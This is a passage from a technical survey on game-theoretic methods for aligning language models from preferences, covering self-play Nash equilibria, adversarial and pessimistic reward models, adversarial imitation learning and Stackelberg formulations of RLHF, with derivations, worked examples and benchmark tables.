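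In another test, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible over an episode while keeping the total from the last quarter below a limit. An agent that earned reward at a steady rate could reach at most four times that limit. SPO consistently exceeded that total by earning more early on and then slowing down, but the baseline often struggled to do so. The baseline's reward model scored each step separately, and a sum of such scores cannot easily represent a limit on the final quarter.

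In the tests with true rewards, SPO made 1 million calls to the preference function and the baseline made 2.5 million. Since SPO compared each episode with 100 others, its total corresponds to 10,000 episodes. Swamy and colleagues did not try to minimise either number, so the totals are not a fair comparison of label efficiency. Both are far too large for human raters. At ten seconds per comparison, 1 million would take one person about 2,800 hours. A computer program supplied the preferences in all these experiments, so the results are good evidence that self-play can find equilibria but weak evidence about how well it performs with real people.

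### The average policy and the last one

The Ant-v3 robot approximated the minimax winner only on average. At any one time it favoured one direction, which kept rotating. Using the average policy would mean storing every policy from training and choosing one at random for each answer, which is impractical for large language models. Averaging the networks' parameters generally wouldn't work either, because the resulting network wouldn't produce the average of their probabilities.

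The three-response example cycles in the same way. Starting from a uniform policy with η = 1, exponential weights increases the probability of b to 69% after five updates. Because a beats b, a then becomes more rewarding and peaks at 76% after 14 updates. Next, c reaches 66% after 19 updates, and b rises again to 93% after 25. A rival that always gives a would beat this latest policy about two-thirds of the time. The average of the 25 policies before it is (35%, 43%, 21%), which is much closer to the minimax winner, and its best rival wins only 54% of the time.

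The swings grow for a reason that the update formula makes clear. Taking logarithms and averaging over the minimax winner π⋆ gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) − η P(π⋆, π_t) + log Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of exp(η r_t(y)) over the current policy's responses. Because the policy's average reward is zero and the exponential curve bends upwards, log Z_t is never negative. The middle term depends on how much the minimax winner beats the current policy. In this cycle, every policy draws with the minimax winner, so that term is always zero and each update moves the policy further away.

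If one response beats all the others, the middle term is positive until the policy puts all its probability on that response. With a small enough learning rate, the last policy then converges too. Poor last-iterate convergence is therefore mainly a problem when preferences are cyclic, so its practical importance depends on how common cycles are.

Similar trouble can occur in games with hidden information. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Even in this small game, the final policies stayed well away from equilibrium. Several methods for language models try to make the last policy converge by changing either the update or the opponent.

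### Pulling the policy back towards a reference

One remedy is the KL penalty from the regularised game. Two well-known methods, Nash-MD and INPO, use an update of the form

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y, opponent)).

The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which is a weighted average of their log-probabilities. Each update therefore pulls the policy slightly back towards the reference before giving more weight to responses that beat the opponent. With β = 0 and the current policy as the opponent, the update is again exponential weights.

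In Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced, the geometric mixture is also the opponent. They proved that the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium π⋆. In terms of the payoff used here, each update satisfies

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + 8η².

The first term shrinks the distance by a fixed fraction, while the second limits how much the update can overshoot. If the learning rate decreases during training, the distance after T updates is at most 32/(β²(T + 1)). This guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. With β = 0.1, it ensures a KL divergence below 0.1 only after about 32,000 updates.

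Nash-MD requires sampling responses from both the current policy and the mixture. The mixture's normalizing constant is as impractical to compute as Z(x) in standard RLHF, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation. For each pair of responses, they update the current policy with a policy gradient, using the preference minus the KL penalty as the reward.

In the summarisation test that PaLM 2 judged, the best version of Nash-MD gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the mixture. It beat pure self-play 59% of the time, a standard RLHF model 60% of the time, and a policy trained only against the reference 84% of the time. It also beat the other ten policies tested.

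The policy trained only against the reference did surprisingly badly. It beat the reference 94% of the time, while pure self-play, which did not train specifically to beat the reference, did so 98% of the time. Perhaps the comparisons became uninformative once the policy was winning nearly all of them. Munos and colleagues warn that they did not tune each method separately and did not intend the experiment to prove one superior, so small differences between the methods mean little.

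### Learning from single comparisons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), use the current policy as the opponent. INPO is easier to run than Nash-MD because all its rollouts come from the current policy. They prove that the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. Their bound is at least four times larger than the one for Nash-MD, and they also assume that the policy's log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's.

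The main innovation is in how INPO calculates the update. For two responses y and y', let

h(y, y') = log π(y)/π(y') − (1−ηβ) · log π_t(y)/π_t(y') − ηβ · log π_ref(y)/π_ref(y').

The next policy is the one for which h(y, y') equals η times the difference between the two responses' expected preferences over the current policy. Taking a ratio removes the scaling factor, as in direct preference optimisation. But the expected preferences are hard to measure, because estimating a single response's win rate to within 10 percentage points can take more than 100 comparisons.

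INPO needs only one comparison for each pair. If y_w wins and y_l loses, it minimises the average of

(h(y_w, y_l) − η)².

A single comparison is a very noisy measure of the difference in win rates, but the noise averages out. Expanding the square leaves one term that depends on the labels, and its average over pairs from the current policy is the same as with the exact win rates. The loss computed from labels therefore differs from the loss computed from exact win rates only by a constant, so both have the same minimizer.

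This works only if both responses are independent samples from the current policy. If the pairs came from an earlier policy, the regression would train the new policy to beat the earlier one.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues modified this rule. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, ran a tournament to find the best and the worst, and trained on that pair. The tournament takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. However, the best and worst of eight are not two independent samples, so the calculation no longer applies exactly.

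The INPO experiments used three iterations on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives its win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. SPPO is a similar self-play method that estimates each response's win rate, and iterative DPO repeats direct preference optimisation on new comparisons.

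| Method | Source of training preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO scored highest, but these figures don't establish that it did so by handling cyclic preferences better. It also beat SPPO and iterative DPO on both benchmarks when the labels came from a reward model, whose preferences can't be cyclic. Switching to a preference model added five points on AlpacaEval and three on Arena-Hard, but part of that gain may come from the preference model's greater accuracy.

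The KL penalty had little effect over such a short run. Setting β to zero reduced INPO's AlpacaEval score from 42.6% to 41.6%, although the proof of last-iterate convergence depends on the penalty. The benchmarks measure success against one fixed opponent. A model could do well on both and still lose badly to a rival trained to exploit it, so the results are weak evidence about its duality gap.

### Moving the reference policy

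Nash-MD and INPO converge only to the regularised equilibrium. Reducing β brings that equilibrium closer to the minimax winner but slows convergence. Wang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by changing the reference policy during training. They call the reference the magnet because it attracts the policy.

Each update maximises the expected preference minus two KL penalties, for distance from the magnet and from the latest policy. The resulting update has the same form as INPO's, with a slightly smaller learning rate, but its guarantee is stronger. With a small enough constant learning rate, each update multiplies the bound on the distance to the regularised equilibrium by 1/(1 + ηβ). For β = 0.1, the largest learning rate that the theorem allows is also about 0.1, so halving the bound takes roughly 70 updates, which is slow but much faster than the 1/T bounds.

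After the policy reaches the regularised equilibrium, it becomes the new magnet and the process starts again. To see why this leads to the minimax winner, write π_n for one magnet and π_{n+1} for the next. The equilibrium condition is

π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) · exp(P(y, π_{n+1})/β).

This looks like exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/β, except that the opponent is the new policy instead of the old one. That difference reverses the direction of the spiral. The distance to the minimax winner now satisfies

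KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{n+1}) = KL(π⋆ ‖ π_n) − P(π⋆, π_{n+1})/β − KL(π_{n+1} ‖ π_n).

Neither subtracted term can be negative, so each change of magnet brings the policy closer until the policy stops moving. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the first change reduces the distance from 0.07 to about 0.003. COMAL, the method from the paper with the Sunday-activities example, also solves a series of regularised games.

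In practice, nobody can tell exactly when a language model has reached the equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues change the magnet after a fixed number of updates. Their proof also doesn't directly cover the training objective they give for language models, in which the current policy's responses compete with responses sampled from the magnet. If training fully optimised that objective, the policy would become the best response to the old magnet, and repeating the process would be exponential weights again, with the same spiralling.

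### Predicting the next opponent

Exponential weights spirals outwards because each update trains the policy against an opponent that is already one update old. Moving the magnet solves this by calculating the equilibrium with the new policy, but that requires a full inner training run. Optimistic methods replace that run with a guess. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented one such method, called ONPO.

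ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy alongside the main one. In each round, it updates the auxiliary policy with the latest reward, then applies the same reward a second time to get the next main policy, on the assumption that the reward will barely change. Combining the two steps gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η(2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y))).

The expression 2r_t − r_{t−1} is a straight-line forecast of the next reward. If a response's reward was 0.3 last time and is 0.2 this time, the forecast is 0.1.

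In the three-response example with η = 1, the main policy after 25 updates is (42%, 40%, 18%), and its best rival wins only 51% of the time. By that point, the ordinary update had put 93% of the probability on b. This learning rate is larger than the theorem permits, but the policy still converges.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy's duality gap after T rounds is at most 4√D/T, compared with 4√D/√T for the ordinary update. Here D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy, and the payoff is a win probability between 0 and 1. With three responses and a uniform start, the first bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 42 rounds, and the second after about 1,760. If the minimax winner is unique, ONPO's last policy also converges to it at an exponential rate, without a KL penalty in the game.

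These guarantees are much less useful for language models. D depends on the probability of the least likely response, so it can easily be in the hundreds, while training often lasts only about three iterations. With D = 100 and T = 3, the bound on the gap is about 13, but the gap can never exceed 1. Evidence of any advantage over so few iterations therefore has to come from experiments.

ONPO takes fairly little compute because it fits the main and auxiliary policies to the same comparisons, using a regression like INPO's, and draws all its rollouts from the current main policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its score was 21.2% higher than the strongest competing method's with Mistral-Instruct as the starting model, and 9.9% higher with Llama-3-8B. These are relative improvements, so a 10% gain would raise a score of 40% to 44%.

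### Playing several opponents

Another way to dampen the cycle is to keep older opponents in the game. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new policy is the best response to an equal mixture of all the previous ones. The average policy converges to an equilibrium, but the method needs rollouts from every past policy.

Munos and colleagues also tested Nash-EMA, a version that needs less computation. Its opponent is a single network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters, weighted towards the most recent. In their summarisation test, the better of its two last policies lost to the best Nash-MD model 61% of the time. Averaging parameters only roughly approximates mixing policies, which may explain part of the difference.

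The game can also have n players, with each policy's payoff being its average preference over the other n − 1. Adding players doesn't change the target, because the minimax winner is still the only policy that gives an equilibrium when every player uses it. Since the payoff is linear, playing against several policies is equivalent to playing against one opponent that picks among them at random. The extra players can make training steadier by preventing the policy from specialising against one opponent, but they require rollouts from more models.

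That equivalence does not hold if the rater sees all n responses together and chooses a favourite. A response's chance of being the favourite of five is generally not the average of its chances of winning each pairwise comparison. A response that always comes second could beat most rivals one at a time and never be the favourite. A multiplayer game with this payoff can have a different equilibrium from the two-player game, and its training data must consist of choices from whole groups of responses.

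## The reward model as an adversary in a min-max problem

In the preference game, a policy competes with another policy. A policy can also compete with an adversarial reward model, which is trained both to predict the raters' labels and to lower the current policy's score. An ordinary reward model is trained only to predict the labels, so it isn't an adversary, even if engineers keep refitting it.

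There are two versions of this game. In the worst-case version, the reward has to agree with the comparisons. Write V(π, r) for the average reward r of responses sampled from π. The objective is

max over π, min over r in R:  V(π, r) − V(π_base, r).

The policy maximises its advantage over a baseline policy π_base, such as the policy that produced the training data, and the reward player minimises this advantage. The reward player chooses from a confidence set R, which contains the reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one.

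The discriminator version uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates D(y), the probability that an output y came from the policy and not from the demonstrator. Its objective, as *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives it, is

min over π, max over D:  E log D(y) + E log(1 − D(y')),

with y sampled from the policy and y' from the demonstrations. The discriminator maximises its accuracy as a classifier and the policy minimises it. The policy's reward is −log D(y), which is high for outputs that pass as demonstrations. (Some papers, such as *Exciting Action* (2024), train D towards 1 on demonstrations instead, which swaps D and 1 − D.)

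The two versions are closely related. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes older imitation methods that take the policy's average cost minus the expert's, maximise it over cost functions c, and minimise the result over policies. Replacing c with −r gives the worst-case objective, with the expert as the baseline and no comparisons constraining the reward. If the reward can be any function, some reward always scores the expert at least as high as the policy, so the policy can do no better than match the demonstrations. Comparisons rule out some rewards, which allows a policy to beat its baseline even in the worst case.

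### The confidence set and the baseline

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the confidence set by how well a reward predicts the labels. With N comparisons and a best-fitting reward r̂, the set contains every r for which

N · Loss(r) ≤ N · Loss(r̂) + ζ,

where Loss is the Bradley-Terry loss and ζ is a chosen amount of slack. Suppose raters preferred one response to another in 70 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting score gap is 0.85. With ζ = 2, the set allows any gap between 0.42 and 1.30, or true win rates from about 60% to 79%. If the result had been 700 out of 1,000, the range would shrink to between 0.71 and 0.99.

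The baseline term is necessary because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Without it, the reward player could lower every score by the same amount and fit the comparisons equally well, so the minimum would depend on that arbitrary shift as well as on the policy's quality. Subtracting V(π_base, r) cancels the shift.

The baseline has zero advantage over itself under every reward, so the policy that solves the max-min problem has a worst-case advantage of at least zero. If the confidence set contains the true reward, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

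A short argument from *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) shows how good the learned policy is compared with the best one. Let A(π) be a policy's true advantage over the baseline and W(π) its worst-case advantage. For the best policy π_best and the learned policy π̂,

A(π_best) − A(π̂) = [A(π_best) − W(π_best)] + [W(π_best) − W(π̂)] + [W(π̂) − A(π̂)].

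The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case advantage. The last bracket can't be positive either, because the worst case is never better than the truth. The loss is therefore at most A(π_best) − W(π_best), which is how far the worst-case estimate from the data falls below the best policy's true advantage. The reward estimates for poor outputs can be badly wrong without affecting this bound. Ordinary reward maximisation lacks this protection, because the policy can concentrate entirely on one output whose reward is overestimated.

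To come within ε of a target policy, the method of Zhan and colleagues needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to C²κ²/ε². The coefficient C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the target policy. If that policy produces some outputs 100 times as often as the dataset does, C² can be as high as 100. The factor κ grows with the largest possible difference in scores, because a label reveals little when one response is far better. It is about 5 if scores differ by at most 1 and about 150 if they can differ by 5, so moving from the first case to the second would multiply the required comparisons by almost 900.

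Coverage is hard to achieve for long outputs. If each of a trajectory's 20 steps is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, the whole trajectory is about a million times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step well is not enough when raters compare whole trajectories, because in some problems a loss remains no matter how many comparisons there are.

This guarantee still holds for old comparisons, provided the raters' preferences haven't changed. If the comparisons cover a good policy, the method finds one about as good. Otherwise, the range of plausible rewards stays wide and the policy may not improve on its baseline.

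### When caution reverses the choice

Suppose the only two responses are A and B. The comparisons place A's reward in [0.6, 0.7] and B's in [0.4, 1.1], and any pair of values in these ranges is possible. A policy trained on the midpoints, 0.65 and 0.75, would choose B. With A as the baseline, B's worst-case advantage is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, while A's is always zero, so the cautious policy chooses A. A policy that gives B with probability p and A otherwise has a worst-case advantage of −0.3p, so mixing doesn't help.

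New comparisons then narrow B's range to [0.72, 0.78]. Its worst-case advantage becomes 0.72 − 0.7 = 0.02, and the policy switches to B. B's midpoint is still 0.75, so the decision changed only because the new comparisons reduced uncertainty.

The first choice also depended on the baseline. If B had been the baseline, A's worst-case advantage would have been 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5, and the policy would have stayed with B. While the ranges are wide, the method keeps the baseline unless the data prove that a change is an improvement. Once B's range has narrowed, the policy chooses B with either baseline.

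This creates a problem for training that collects its own comparisons. A policy that always answers A never generates B, so comparing its outputs would never narrow B's range, and the informative responses have to come from another source.

### Preference-based policy optimisation

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, which appeared at the AAAI conference, adds a second policy for this purpose. The method, PbPO, runs in episodes and uses the previous episode's policy as the baseline. Each episode has two steps:

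1. Find an "enhancer" policy whose responses differ from the baseline's in ways that earlier comparisons have not tested. Sample one response from each of the two policies, obtain a preference label and add the comparison to the dataset.
2. Rebuild the confidence set from all the comparisons so far, and choose the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline.

To measure what is untested, PbPO represents each response as a list of d numerical features. Let g be a candidate policy's average features minus the baseline's. The enhancer maximises gᵀΣ⁻¹g. The matrix Σ starts as a small multiple of the identity and gains vvᵀ for each compared pair of responses, where v is the difference between their features. Suppose Σ starts as the identity and 99 comparisons were between responses that differed only by one unit of length. Another one-unit difference in length scores 1/100, while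 a one-unit difference in formality, which nobody has compared, scores 1.

The steps complement each other. A cautious policy falls short of the best policy by at most the uncertainty about the best policy's advantage over the baseline. The enhancer is the policy whose advantage over the baseline is most uncertain, so labeling its responses tends to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty. With only d features to learn about, this uncertainty shrinks fairly quickly.

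Jia proves that the total regret over K episodes grows roughly as κd√K when the reward scores whole responses, so the average regret per episode halves when K quadruples. No algorithm can achieve regret below about d√K. If the reward scores each of H tokens separately, the bound becomes κdH^(3/2)√K and the lower limit becomes dH√K. The regret counts only the main policy's responses, so poor responses from the enhancer don't increase it. In a deployed system, users should probably not receive the enhancer's responses.

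The exact max-min step is too hard to solve with neural networks. As Zhan and colleagues also suggest, PbPO replaces the strict limit on the reward with a penalty, so that the reward player minimises

V(π, r) − V(π_base, r) + w · Loss(r),

where w sets how much the fit to the comparisons matters. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward model. The regret bounds cover the exact version, with a reward that is linear in fixed features, and don't carry over automatically to this one.

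In the penalised objective, the comparisons in Loss(r) can come from any earlier policy, but V(π, r) is an average over the current policy's responses. If old rollouts replaced current ones in V(π, r), the reward player would lower the scores of responses the policy no longer gives, and errors in its current responses would go unchecked.

Jia tested PbPO on two 7-billion-parameter language models over 300 episodes, with 32 new comparisons per episode. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

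| Method | Comparisons | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | fixed set | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| PPO | fixed set | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| PPO with a refitted reward model | new ones each episode | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| PbPO, whole-response reward | new ones each episode | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, token-level reward | new ones each episode | 57.6% | 72.4% |

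The comparison with refitted PPO is the most informative, because both methods collect new labels throughout training. PbPO was ahead by 7.7 and 4.8 points. Removing the enhancer lowered PbPO's final accuracy, and replacing the adversarial reward with an ordinary refitted one lowered it considerably more, which suggests that the game itself helped. But accuracy on exam questions isn't the same as human preference, and GPT-4's labels may have taught these much weaker models which answers were correct.

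### A supervised loss that replaces the adversary

When the comparisons are fixed in advance, it is possible to solve the game without training an adversary at all. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the penalised worst-case objective and add the usual KL term:

max over π, min over r:  V(π, r) − V(π_base, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + w · Loss(r).

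They first swap the order of the maximum and minimum. This is valid if, for example, the average of any two allowed reward functions is also allowed, which need not hold for the functions that a particular neural network can represent. The policy then responds to a known reward, so its best choice is the standard RLHF solution π_r, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the value of its part of the objective is the average of β log Z(x). What remains is to minimise over r

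E [β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] + w · Loss(r),  with y sampled from π_base.

Writing r in terms of π_r, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, cancels Z(x) and leaves

−β · E log π_r(y | x) + w · Loss(r),

apart from a constant. The expectation is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses, and Loss(r), written in terms of the policy, is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO). If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, RPO amounts to running DPO while also training the model to imitate the winners.

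Their small example shows the benefit. It has three responses, a, b and c, and one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO reaches its lowest loss once the probability of b is zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. The trained policy could therefore give c half the time, although c is the worst response and appears in no comparison. The supervised term prevents this by raising the probability of a to 1.

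Evidence from larger models is mixed. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% with another, but the test used only 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of about four points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and barely changed it for the second. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later reported that RPO did worse than DPO on summarization, with win rates against human-written summaries of 34.0% and 38.8% respectively. A more reliable finding is that RPO prevents much of the fall in the probability of preferred responses that occurs under DPO.

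RPO needs no rollouts during training, so policy lag can't affect it. But its comparisons stay fixed, and the supervised term keeps the policy close to responses written or sampled before training began.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent from an expert's trajectories alone. Copying the expert's action in each situation is simpler but needs a lot of data, because small mistakes take the agent into situations the expert never encountered. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by inferring a cost function for whole trajectories, but many versions must run reinforcement learning again each time the cost function changes.

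GAIL instead alternates small updates, so neither side has to finish its optimisation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes each iteration as sampling trajectories from the current policy, updating the discriminator on these and the expert's trajectories, and then improving the policy with TRPO, using the updated discriminator to provide the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same cycle, with the discriminator fixed during each policy update. In *Exciting Action*, which trained simulated humanoids with muscles to walk, the policy and the discriminator took turns, with one gradient step each.

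To see why the discriminator needs current rollouts, consider the best discriminator for a fixed policy. For each output it maximises π(y) log D + p(y) log(1 − D), where p(y) is the output's probability in the demonstrations. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(y) = π(y)/(π(y) + p(y)),

and so the reward is −log D(y) = log(1 + p(y)/π(y)). Outputs that the policy gives too rarely have high rewards, and outputs that it gives too often have low ones. The policy's own probability is in the denominator, so the reward is out of date as soon as the policy changes. When the policy matches the demonstrations, D is 0.5 everywhere, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, and no output is more rewarding than another.

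Suppose a language model is learning from a help desk whose staff answer directly 90% of the time and ask a clarifying question first the other 10%. The model starts with these proportions reversed. The discriminator learns to recognise a set of outputs, called negative examples, as the policy's. The table gives the rewards from the best discriminator for different sets of negative examples.

| Source of negative examples | Direct answers | Questions | Reward for answering | Reward for asking |
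|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Policy that matches the staff | 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Policy that has overshot | 99% | 1% | 0.65 | 2.40 |
| Buffer: half starting policy, half matching policy | 50% | 50% | 1.03 | 0.18 |

The discriminator trained on the starting policy's rollouts correctly rewards direct answers. If it were never updated, the model would keep shifting towards them until it stopped asking questions. A discriminator trained on current rollouts would stop rewarding the shift once 90% of the model's responses were direct answers, and would push the model back if it overshot.

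A fixed discriminator has a worse problem with outputs that neither the staff nor the starting policy ever produced. Suppose the model begins to answer with a long string of apologies, which the discriminator was never trained on. If the discriminator's estimate of D happens to be 0.05, the reward is 3.0, higher than for a direct answer, and the model would learn to apologise. Once the discriminator is trained with the apologies as negative examples, D rises towards 1 and the reward falls towards zero.

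Ho and Ermon's gradient formula explains this more generally. The derivative of the maximum over cost functions is the policy gradient for the cost function that is worst for the current policy. If the cost function was fitted to an earlier policy, the update follows the gradient of a different objective.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to language models. The demonstrations are human-written or other high-quality answers, and the negative examples are answers from the model's previous iteration. SPIN calculates the reward from the ratio between the new and previous models' probabilities, so, like DPO, it has no separate reward network. It generates new negative examples for each iteration because training on the old ones would keep pushing the model away from answers it had already stopped giving.

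### A discriminator with a buffer

Reusing old rollouts as negative examples saves computation but changes the target. In the last row of the table, the model already matches the staff, but half the buffer still comes from the starting policy, so a direct answer earns 0.85 more than a question. The next updates therefore make the model ask too few questions. The rewards become equal only when the buffer as a whole matches the demonstrations, and a policy can achieve that by overshooting to offset its old rollouts.

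The error from old rollouts fades as new ones replace them, so a short buffer mostly adds a delay. A very long buffer makes the game resemble fictitious play. The discriminator then compares the demonstrations with the average policy, and the latest policy may differ from both.

Old negative examples can be useful too. If the model has stopped apologising, a discriminator trained only on recent rollouts may gradually lose the ability to recognise apologies, and they could return. A reasonable compromise is to train mostly on current rollouts and keep a few old failures. Weighting each stored rollout by its importance ratio would correct the proportions, but only for outputs in the buffer.

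### Adversarial prompts

The adversary can also choose the questions. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, train one language model μ to write prompts that expose weaknesses in another, π:

max over π, min over μ:  E [r(x, y) − B(x)],  with x sampled from μ and y from π(· | x).

The reward r is fixed and measures how safe the response is. B(x) is a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. It is subtracted from the objective, which μ minimises, so it encourages variety. Without it, μ could settle on the single most damaging prompt, and π would learn to handle little else. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average policies approach an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, although their practical algorithm returns the final policies. Each model also trains against its opponent's version from the previous round.

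### Instability, excessive caution and cost

Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy is optimising a reward that keeps changing. Some methods avoid the problem by solving one player's side exactly, as RPO does with its formula for the best policy. Xu and colleagues replace policy training with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the reward model is trained during the adversarial phase. They then freeze the reward model and train a policy on it with PPO. GAIL instead uses TRPO, which limits the size of each policy update. According to Ho and Ermon, this keeps noisy gradients from making training diverge.

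A more fundamental objection is that the worst case may be very unlikely. In the interval example, the cautious policy stays with A even though B's midpoint is higher. If B's true reward is 0.75, the policy gets about 0.1 less reward on every response than it would by choosing B. The size of the confidence set is also hard to justify for neural networks, since the theory sets ζ using a measure of the reward class's complexity, and this measure is rarely known. In practice, the weight w is tuned. Jia found that PbPO performed similarly at the two largest weights tested, but that the reward model failed to learn when the weight was zero.

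Defenders can reply that some caution is unavoidable, and that the usual KL penalty is a cruder form of it. The KL penalty discourages every response that is unusual for the reference policy, including those the comparisons clearly support. Xu and colleagues tested this by training 1-billion-parameter models to summarise posts, with and without the penalty. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones.

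| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to a collapse, while the adversarial reward gave its best result. The policy trained on the adversarial reward had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference, compared with about 10 for the penalised policies. It is surprising that the reward model worked so far outside the region its guarantee covers, because it had trained only against best-of-64 policies, which can't diverge by more than about 3.2 from the policy they sample from. Still, the best adversarial result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a cautious reward can replace the penalty than that replacing it improves results.

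Caution also can't correct a mistaken assumption about preferences. The guarantees of Zhan, Liu, Xu and Jia all require that the reward model can represent the true reward. If preferences are cyclic, no true reward exists, and the worst case over a set of wrong rewards guarantees little.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation and data they need. RPO adds one term to a supervised loss. PbPO trains a policy, an enhancer and a reward model, and needs new labels in every episode. GAIL needs no labels beyond its demonstrations, but its discriminator needs a steady supply of current rollouts. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) points out that algorithms such as TRPO often require a large number of interactions with the environment. These interactions are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a physical robot, so the temptation to reuse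 old rollouts is strongest with robots.

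## The policy and the reward model as leader and follower

In ordinary iterative RLHF, the reward model is trained only to predict raters' labels on the policy's latest outputs, so it isn't an adversary. The two players' payoffs are only partly aligned. If the reward model scores an output too high, the policy gains while the prediction error grows. If it scores a good output too low, both do badly, and if it scores that output correctly, both do well. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and it can matter which player moves first.

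### Why the order of play matters

Suppose an assistant can answer in one paragraph or two. Raters value the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0.6. The reward model has a single parameter w and scores each answer at w times its number of paragraphs. After every round, engineers refit w to minimise the squared error on the policy's current answers. (Numerical ratings keep the arithmetic simpler than comparisons would, and the example leaves out the KL penalty.)

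If the policy always gives long answers, the refit sets w to 0.3. Long answers then score 0.6, which is correct, and short ones score 0.3. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although users get the worse answer. If the policy always gave short answers, w would be 1 and the policy's score would rise to 1. This is not an equilibrium, because with w fixed at 1 a long answer would score 2, and ordinary training would push the policy back towards long answers.

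Once the refit is taken into account, a policy that commits to short answers earns 1 instead of 0.6. This is the solution of a Stackelberg game, in which the leader chooses a strategy knowing that the follower will observe it and make its best response. When the best response is unique, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. In the zero-sum preference game, committing first brings no advantage, since the minimax theorem gives the same value for either order of play.

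Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's usual objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's average prediction error on rollouts from the policy. With the policy as leader, the game is

max over θ:  F(θ) = J(θ, φ⋆(θ)),  where φ⋆(θ) minimises L(θ, φ) over φ.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) proves that a Stackelberg game between two policies acting in a shared environment has the same form. Once the leader's policy is fixed, its actions become part of the follower's environment, so the follower faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

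### Policy first or reward first

In 2024, Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues proposed STA-RLHF, a method in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the method as using nested optimisation to search for the Stackelberg equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues also have the policy lead, but they derive the leader's gradient explicitly.

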